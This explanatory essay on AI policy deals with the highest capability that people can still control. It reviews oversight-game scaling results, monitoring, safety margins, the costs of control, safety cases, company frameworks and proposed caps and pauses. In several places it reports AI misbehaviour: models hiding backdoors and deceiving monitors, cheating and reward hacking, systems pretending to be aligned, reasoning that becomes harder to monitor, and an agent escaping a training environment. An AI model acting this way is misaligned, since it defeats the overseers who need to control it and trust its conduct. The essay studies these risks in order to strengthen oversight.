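| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the true side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw hidden in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

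Debate had a far higher success rate than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time. Success also fell as the capability gap between overseer and opponent widened. In Debate and Wargames, models with greater general ability were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the opponents more, mainly because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked, not because they hid it better.

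The estimates assume that people oversee the strongest system through a chain of models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. Whether a chain helps depends on which side has the advantage when the overseer and the model it oversees are equally capable. If neither side does and general ability helps both equally, overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps lowers this to 6 per cent, because each step succeeds only 24 per cent of the time. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal capability, one step succeeds 50 per cent of the time and two steps together succeed 58 per cent.

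Engels and colleagues calculated the percentages in the table by extending straight lines fitted to the game results, which assumes the trends don't level off. In the Backdoor Code games that models actually played, even the strongest opponents won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The models were also told to play a part, and Arena ratings partly measure which answers people like. The study is therefore stronger evidence that oversight weakens as the gap grows than it is of how much oversight weakens at a given gap.

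Even so, the formula shows that an overseer would need a rating about 1,200 points above its opponent's to meet a strict tolerance, such as one loss in 1,000 games. A company could use this kind of oversight, but it would need other safeguards as well to reduce the risk to one in 10,000.

Later studies agree that the overseer's own ability matters, though not always in the same direction. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic raised the weaker judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could check both conditions before relying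 on a critic.

People may benefit more from debate than weaker models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Most weaker AI judges made no comparable gain, and some became less accurate. However, 57.6 per cent is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers.

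Changing the procedure can help weak judges too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weakened judge given an extra turn of debate trained a model almost as accurately as a standard judge did with fewer turns. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the models resolve their disagreement together instead of arguing. This helped the weakest judges by 6.3 per cent on average but made stronger judges slightly worse, so a company may need to change its procedure as its overseers improve.

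Monitoring follows a similar pattern in some experiments and the opposite pattern in others. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that larger monitors caught more cheating but that stronger models were harder to catch. By contrast, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, cites an experiment with a very accurate lie detector in which undetected deception fell from 34 to 14 per cent as models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. A general curve therefore cannot replace tests of a company's own safeguards on its own tasks. There may not even be a curve for human review of large volumes of AI work, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known research on scaling human oversight to that amount of output.

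### How far below the limit to stop

Once a company has estimated the containment limit, it has to decide how close to it a model can be before training a successor is too risky. It needs to decide before training, because it has to contain the new model even while testing it. If *L* is the estimated limit, *J* the largest jump between models so far, and *u* an allowance for errors in measuring the current model and the limit, the company should train a successor only if the current model's score is at most

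*L* − *J* − *u*.

With a limit of 180 points, a largest jump of 8 and an allowance of 5, the company should stop at 167.

Using the average jump instead could understate the risk of exceeding the limit, because progress is uneven. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, so if a new leading model arrived every two months, the average gain would be 2.3 points. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 raised the record by one point, from 160 to 161, according to ProPakistani (2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised it by five, which is more than four months of average progress. A company with a 177-point model and a limit of 180 would expect the next model to score about 179, but a five-point jump would take it to 182, over the limit.

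The record also understates some of the jumps a company has to plan for, because it rises only by a new model's lead over the previous best model from any developer. GPT-6 Astra scored 8 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company should therefore compare successive models from the same developer, including its own unreleased ones.

Single abilities can rise much faster than a general score. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10 per cent of the hardest problems on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 solved 88 per cent a few months later. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the same model scored 65.5 per cent on the company's software benchmark, against 45.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. This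 was the largest jump Mercor had recorded between consecutive leading releases. Percentages change fastest in the middle of a test's range, which exaggerates such leaps. Still, if control depends mainly on one ability, the margin has to cover jumps in that ability.

A margin equal to the largest jump so far may still be too small. If a company has seen nine jumps and there is no trend in their size, the next has a 1 in 10 chance of being larger than all of them. The company would need to have seen 99 jumps to reduce that chance to 1 in 100. If jumps are getting larger, past jumps are an even worse guide to the size of the next one.

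A company can leave a smaller margin if it tests a model during training and stops training when the model gets too close to the limit. The margin then has to cover the largest jump in capability between tests, rather than between finished models. It must also cover any capability that later training, better tools and better surrounding software will add.

### Comparing the cost of control with the alternatives

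To find the cost limit, a company could randomly divide several hundred of its real tasks into three groups. A strong system does the first group under full safeguards, a weaker system does the second under lighter ones, and people do the third without AI. Reviewers who don't know who did the work then decide whether to accept it.

For a fair comparison, the safeguards for both systems must keep the risk within the same tolerance. Otherwise the weaker system might look cheap only because the company took a larger risk with it. The costs must include computing power, investigations of false alarms, delays and a share of the cost of building the enclosure. A task that the safeguards forbid counts as not done. Staff should be unable to withdraw tasks after learning the group assignments, since developers in METR's second experiment held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

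The following results are invented. Each group has 100 tasks, and an hour of human time costs $100.

| | Strong system, full safeguards | Weaker system, lighter safeguards | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks accepted | 80 | 55 | 90 |
| Human hours | 200 | 180 | 900 |
| Computing cost | $12,000 | $2,000 | – |
| Total cost | $32,000 | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| Accepted tasks per $1,000 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 1.0 |
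| Accepted tasks per human hour | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The weaker system does more per dollar, so it is the better choice for a company with plenty of tasks and a fixed budget. The stronger system does more per hour of human time, which makes it better for a company that has money but can't find enough qualified reviewers.

If the company has only these 100 tasks, neither ratio is enough to determine which system leaves more net useful work. The strong system completes 25 more tasks than the weaker one for an extra $12,000, or $480 each, so it leaves more net useful work if an accepted task is worth more than $480. At $1,000 a task, it leaves $48,000 of net useful work, compared with $35,000 for the weaker system, even though it does less work per dollar. The cost limit depends on net useful work, so the company has to value the tasks as well as count them.

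The company could add a fourth group in which the strong system works with ordinary review but without the safeguards against bad aims. The difference between that group and the first would be the control overhead. The company would have to give the fourth group harmless tasks on a sealed copy of its systems, because otherwise the experiment would create the risk that the safeguards exist to prevent.

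Published comparisons of models usually leave out safeguards. Signal65 (2026), a consultancy, ranks models by "correct work per dollar" and still prefers the cheaper GLM-5.2 to Claude Fable 5.1 for a service desk with well-organised data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the scores are treated as success rates and only that time is counted, the newer model completes about twice as many tasks an hour. That advantage would disappear if its safeguards added 43 minutes more to each task than the older model's did.

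A single comparison covers only the systems in it, so to predict the cost limit, a company would have to repeat the experiment at several capability levels and measure how fast the overhead grows. Canale did something similar for safety training. In one set of small models, the computing needed to keep the success rate of attacks below 10 per cent rose with the 0.6th power of model size, so doubling the size required about 1.5 times as much. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, and safety training is only a small part of the cost of control.

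Canale also proves that when several costs grow at different rates, measurements on small models underestimate how fast the total will grow later. For example, suppose one safeguard's cost starts at 100 and grows by half with each level, while another's starts at 1 and triples. The total grows about 1.5-fold from level 1 to level 2 but 2.3-fold from level 8 to level 9, because the second safeguard costs more by then. A company that extrapolated from its early systems would therefore overestimate the cost limit.

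### From measurements to a safety case

No test alone can show that a powerful system is within a strict tolerance. The developer has to combine test results with arguments about how the system works and what it can reach. Other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI. It defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. The developer has to argue that the probability of catastrophe over a stated period of use is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1 per cent.

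The developer first describes the system, including the people and software around the model, and lists the outcomes it must prevent. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, breaks the system into parts, and estimates the risk from each part and from their interactions. For example, if there are ten separate ways to cause a catastrophe, the developer could meet the 0.1 per cent threshold by showing that each has a probability of at most 0.01 per cent. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four types of argument for such claims.

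| Argument | Claim | Where it can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards | Below the danger threshold |
| Control | The system could not cause a catastrophe with its present safeguards | Up to the containment limit |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | Any level, if people can verify the system's aims |
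| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | Any level, if people can trust the advisers |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems become more capable. METR's case for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which relied on the model's short time horizon, was an inability argument. A developer can make such an argument by giving the model simplified versions of dangerous tasks and training it to do as well as it can. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. Once it succeeds, the developer needs a control argument that shows the safeguards would stop even the best plan the model could carry out.

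When control arguments fail too, the developer has to take the large step of relying on the system's aims or on another AI's judgement. Trustworthiness arguments, which rely on the system's aims, can fail in rare situations that no test included, or when a system only pretends to be aligned until it sees a good opportunity. Deference arguments, which rely on another AI's judgement, depend on trustworthiness arguments because people first have to establish that the advising AI is honest.

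Clymer and colleagues rated 16 examples of these arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they can provide and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three. One of the best was based on models' written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that by October 2026 researchers had outlined what a safety case based on control might look like, but nobody had demonstrated one.

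Developers write these cases about their own products, so Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous.

Experts also worry about who makes the estimates. In August 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which it had conducted with the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The survey asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part.

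| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| Companies should prepare a safety case if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.97 |
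| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts answered in September and October 2024, before the tests and incidents of 2026, and the survey assumed that thresholds were worth having. Even so, they expressed no strong opinion on whether a company should have to withhold a system whenever its estimated risk exceeded the threshold (average 0.00). Schuett and colleagues think this is mainly because the estimates are unreliable. Respondents from the private sector were less convinced than others that weaknesses in current tests make capability thresholds hard to set (average 0.67 against 1.46).

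## How company thresholds and proposed caps compare with this limit

AI companies publish capability thresholds, but nearly all of these mark the point where a model becomes dangerous, not the point where people can no longer control it. Anthropic sets its thresholds in a responsible scaling policy, Google DeepMind in a frontier safety framework and OpenAI in a preparedness framework. All three work in roughly the same way. When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place before going further.

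Company thresholds are danger thresholds in the terms used here. Suppose a company's danger threshold is at level 3 and its containment limit is at level 5. Systems at levels 4 and 6 are both above the threshold, so the company needs safeguards for both, but adequate safeguards exist only for the level 4 system. The threshold doesn't distinguish between the two systems.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of framework that pairs a measure of risk with a measure of control. If a model's dangerous abilities pass a set level, the measured effectiveness of the safeguards has to pass a matching level, which the company chooses to keep the residual risk within its tolerance. If the safeguards can't reach that level, the company pauses. A company that followed such a framework would therefore pause at its containment limit.

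Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

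These scores involve some judgement, and they cover written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. But unless a company states its tolerance, outsiders can't work out where its containment limit is.

### What OpenAI's framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds.

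| Ability | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Does the same to many hardened, critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
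| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level it also requires them during development, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

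That promise is the closest the framework comes to a limit on capability, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard. After that, it only has to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders makes a recommendation, which top management can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

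OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system with weaker safeguards. It would have to announce the change, conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer could lead all the others to lower their standards to just above its own. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that standards could weaken collectively as a result. Each company's stated containment limit would then rise without any improvement in its ability to contain AI.

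### The first "Critical" model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and could alert staff to interrupt it.

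The pause was partial because work that met the new requirements could continue. The framework may have required more, depending on whether OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard. OpenAI listed its new controls but did not estimate how much risk would remain with them in place.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed less than four weeks later, on 3 September, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported the release the next day. By then OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), the company limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open more advanced functions in stages through a programme for defenders. It therefore kept the capability and narrowed the deployment setting, which is a legitimate way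 to bring a model below the containment limit. One would expect this from the framework, in which OpenAI says that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

But monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was getting weaker at the same time. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the same system card reports a substantial decline in how well monitors can follow the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's response in August had included monitors that read this reasoning. OpenAI's thresholds measure only what a model can do, so a model can become harder to monitor without crossing one.

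There were also doubts about who was assessing the models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from August that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached the thresholds. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. The framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for the recommendation, so OpenAI may still have had some internal check, though the group can only be as well informed as the people who do the testing.

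OpenAI deserves some credit for acting when it could not rule out the danger, instead of waiting for proof. The threshold worked as a warning, but no one could tell from it whether the response was enough. Astra may have been above or below the containment limit when OpenAI released it.

### Limits relative to people

By October, some people in the industry wanted a stricter measure, a cap on how intelligent future systems may become. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that several speakers at a conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders suggested this but gave few details. The conference rules prevented Newton from naming the speakers.

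OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

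This is much closer to the maximum controllable capability than the thresholds in OpenAI's framework, because the permitted level depends on how well AI can be controlled. If developers had agreed to it by September, the decline in Astra's monitorability would have been a reason to hold the model back, however well it did on other tests.

A limit relative to people makes most sense for oversight. In the formula Engels and colleagues used for their oversight games, an overseer's chance of success depends only on the gap between the two ratings, so if people became better overseers, AI systems could improve by the same amount without making oversight less reliable. A relative limit makes less sense for containment, because a barrier's strength depends on how well its builders made it, and a system could break through it while still being worse than people at most other things.

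OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", but this measure is also poorly suited to the limit. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and it ranks models only against one another, so developers would need another test to establish how far a given score is above human ability.

Constantin notes that OpenAI named no level for the first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, because a developer can't exceed a limit that has no stated level. But it is too harsh on the idea of evolving limits, since the containment limit also evolves and is still binding on any given day.

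In September, OpenAI voluntarily stopped training and testing its strongest models when an agent got out of a training environment. The company says the pause had "a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

### Amodei's waiting periods

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive published a different plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are so large. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

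Amodei wants laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider measures to pace development. Under the speed limit, a company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later models. An agency could lengthen this period.

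The waiting period limits how fast capability can grow but doesn't set a maximum. A model that exceeds the containment limit on its first day will still exceed it on day 91 unless somebody has improved the safeguards. But the wait gives people time to find out whether the model exceeds the limit, and it prevents the model from helping to build a stronger successor before they do. It addresses the control lag more than the limit itself. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training, internal use or release when a model presents an unacceptable risk. A regulator that used this power consistently would be enforcing a containment limit based on its own risk tolerance.

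Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. Most conspicuously, it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay. A company that took the containment limit seriously would act this way, because it has to be ready to contain a model before training it.

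In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time such measures gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which has a computer model of AI progress.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
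| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The six-week pretraining delay has a much smaller effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days because the company's other research continues, though the model's estimate is probably slightly too low.

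Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, because losing six weeks on a flagship model may hurt a company commercially a good deal while hardly changing when the most capable systems arrive. The estimate also doesn't account for what Anthropic wanted the time for. If the company uses the six weeks to make its security much better, its containment limit will rise, which would be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

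Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how long it will take to make much stronger systems safe. Amodei thinks that with the right choices people can make the risks very small, and that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any such lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate that agreement, and resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

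### Plan A and Aguirre's forbidden combination

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for its preferred policy, contains such an agreement. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Development pauses either close to the level of top human experts (Min-H in the roadmap's terms) or at the highest capability that can be controlled (Max-C), whichever is lower.

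Plan A is the only proposal here that explicitly uses the maximum controllable capability. Under this plan, the exact limit matters only if it is low, because the pause comes at the same point as long as people can control systems well beyond the level of top experts. If control fails earlier, the limit determines when everyone has to stop, so an error in locating it is much more serious.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that restricting large data centres would not be enough. Researchers might publish a learning method so efficient that a superhuman system could run on modest hardware, which would make a pause at any level almost impossible to enforce. The reader wanted to restrict the publication of such research. Supporters of the plan replied that it already includes significant attempts to slow this kind of progress, and that secrecy would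 make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. Another commenter asked what would keep the agreement stable if both governments had such a method and each could use it secretly, a problem that keeping the research from the public would not solve.

Anthony Aguirre would instead draw the line at systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith, in *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety*, summarises Aguirre's 2025 proposal as giving up on such systems and building "tool AI". Developers could still build a highly capable but narrow system for designing drugs, or a general assistant that acts only when a person tells it to. Aguirre hopes that these tools would provide much of what people want from the more dangerous systems.

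Aguirre's proposal would prohibit systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. This matches the limit of control better than a cap on a single score, because systems with that combination are the hardest to control. However, the proposal would allow a narrow system that was superhuman at finding software flaws, even though such a system might be beyond anyone's ability to contain. Autonomy also depends partly on what a system is permitted to do, so a user could turn a general and highly capable tool into an agent by giving it a goal, some tools and the freedom to continue. A developer who built a system just short of the prohibited combination would have to prevent every user from doing this.

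Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, agrees that developers can steer AI as well as stop it. But he suspects that people would have to give up more than proponents of strategies like Aguirre's tend to assume.

| Proposal | Cap | Condition for going further | Does it cover failed containment? | Does it cover excessive cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A halt at the Critical level | A written standard, and safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient | In part | No |
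| OpenAI's November proposal | Capability relative to people | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Yes, but with no level named | Indirectly, through shared rules |
| Amodei's plan | The speed of self-improvement | Time, and no objection from the government | In part | Indirectly, through law |
| Plan A | Capability, at or below top-expert level | Enough progress on safety | Yes | Indirectly, through an agreement |
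| Aguirre's proposal | Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Leaving one of the three low | For that combination | No |

None of these proposals sets a limit at the point where control costs more than the work is worth. A government has little reason to set one, since a company that overspends on safeguards mostly hurts itself, but the company may quietly drop some of them. A safety tax that everyone pays makes this less tempting, though somebody still has to check that the safeguards stay in use after the first approval. Cost also influences companies' own decisions. Under OpenAI's framework, its Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that are as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

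### Should developers stop at the limit?

The case for stopping at the maximum controllable capability depends on four premises:

1. Above some level of capability, no available safeguards can control a system.
2. Developers can locate that level before they build a system above it.
3. Systems below that level are useful enough to help raise it.
4. Developers will hold to the limit, or somebody can make them.

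If all four are true, a developer should stop at the limit, use the systems it can control to improve its safeguards, and continue when the limit has risen.

Few people would argue that today's safeguards could control a system of any capability, so a better objection to the first premise is that the limit may not matter. If developers succeed in giving a very capable system good aims, people could use it safely without being able to contain it, and stopping would sacrifice its benefits without making people safer. Amodei's confidence that people can build AI safely suggests a similar view.

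But developers would have to know that the aims were good, and for now they can't verify this. The objection therefore changes the conclusion more than the premise. Developers should stop at the limit unless they have strong evidence that a system's aims are good. Carlsmith has a similar arrangement in mind. Developers would show restraint at each new level of development and move on only after meeting a standard they could realistically meet, rather than pausing once and then resuming the race.

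The events of August 2026 are a problem for the second premise. Astra already existed when OpenAI concluded, after a few days of evaluations, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model. The cyber-range results changed just as abruptly from one model to the next. Lifland, who supports letting governments block dangerous models, expects contested judgement calls to be unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

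Developers do not need to know exactly where the limit is if they stop some distance below their best estimate and have to show that a new system is controllable before they build it. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule was of this kind, although the company applied it late. Such a rule will sometimes make developers stop too early, and a stricter standard of proof will make them do so more often. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof or an overwhelming consensus before development can continue.

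Stopping too early matters because of the third premise. If control fails at a fairly low capability level, the systems below that level may be too weak to do much of the research that would raise it, leaving the developer with no good way to start again. Lifland does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI help. A long wait is also dangerous, since people die, wars and pandemics can happen, and a less careful developer may take the lead.

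Carlsmith weighs such a wait against the other risks people would face in the meantime. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than the two combined.

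Suppose the risk of catastrophe from building superintelligence starts at 20 per cent and halves with each year of research. The fourth year of delay reduces it by 1.25 percentage points and the fifth by about 0.6, so someone who cares only about people alive today would stop waiting after four years. Someone who cares about the survival of civilisation would wait as long as each year reduces the risk by more than 0.1 points. The seventh year reduces it by 0.16 points and the eighth by 0.08, so that person would wait seven years. If research made no progress and the risk stayed at 20 per cent, neither person would gain anything by waiting, so the decision depends on how fast the risk falls as well as how high it is.

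Nick Bostrom used similar reasoning in 2026 to argue that a delay of at most a few years is worthwhile for people alive today. Carlsmith thinks leaving out future generations is a serious moral omission, and that several years of delay, or possibly many more, would be easy to justify in an ideal world. The calculation supports the objection in one respect, because it gives no reason to wait at a level where nobody is learning anything. A developer choosing where to stop therefore has to consider how much research its systems can do there.

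A pause can also make the next step more dangerous. If companies stopped training new models for a year but continued their research and kept buying chips, the first model afterwards might be a year's progress ahead of the last. That is about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the 8 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so companies would need a larger safety margin than before the pause. They could avoid such a large jump by restarting with smaller models and testing each one before training the next, but a company anxious to catch up would be tempted to skip the intermediate models.

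People reject the fourth premise most often. Newton points out that nobody has the means to enforce a cap on intelligence, that no single company or country could impose one, and that the American government opposed the idea in October. AI leaders had just signed a "morally binding" accord with the president, and the conference speakers apparently thought nothing proposed so far was enough.

A company acting alone can use its lead to slow down until its competitors catch up, or it can drop out of the race and leave the danger to the companies that remain. Many people conclude that every company will keep racing whatever the others do.

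Carlsmith replies that this assumes the wrong game. In one example, a country that rushes to superintelligence alone has a 50 per cent chance of causing human extinction. If its rival gets there first, the chance is 60 per cent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 per cent. A country therefore has reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if its rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

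If extinction counts as 0 and a world order led by one's own country counts as 100, rushing alone is worth 50 on average. Mutual restraint is worth more if the country values the resulting shared order at more than about 56, since 0.9 × 56 is just over 50. Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so expecting the other to cheat can be enough to start the race.

The result depends on what each side believes about the risk. A government that put the risk at 5 per cent if it rushed and 1 per cent if nobody did would rush unless it valued the shared order at more than 96. The sides therefore need some agreement on the danger before they can agree on the game, and evidence from tests and incidents may do more to produce that agreement than any treaty's design.

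Carlsmith's main worries about enforcement are that international restraint would concentrate power over AI in a few hands and that poorly chosen restraint would let authoritarian governments gain ground. Carlsmith still wants governments and companies to build the capacity to slow or stop AI development before anyone is certain it will be needed, because a developer that discovers it has passed the limit will have little time to negotiate.
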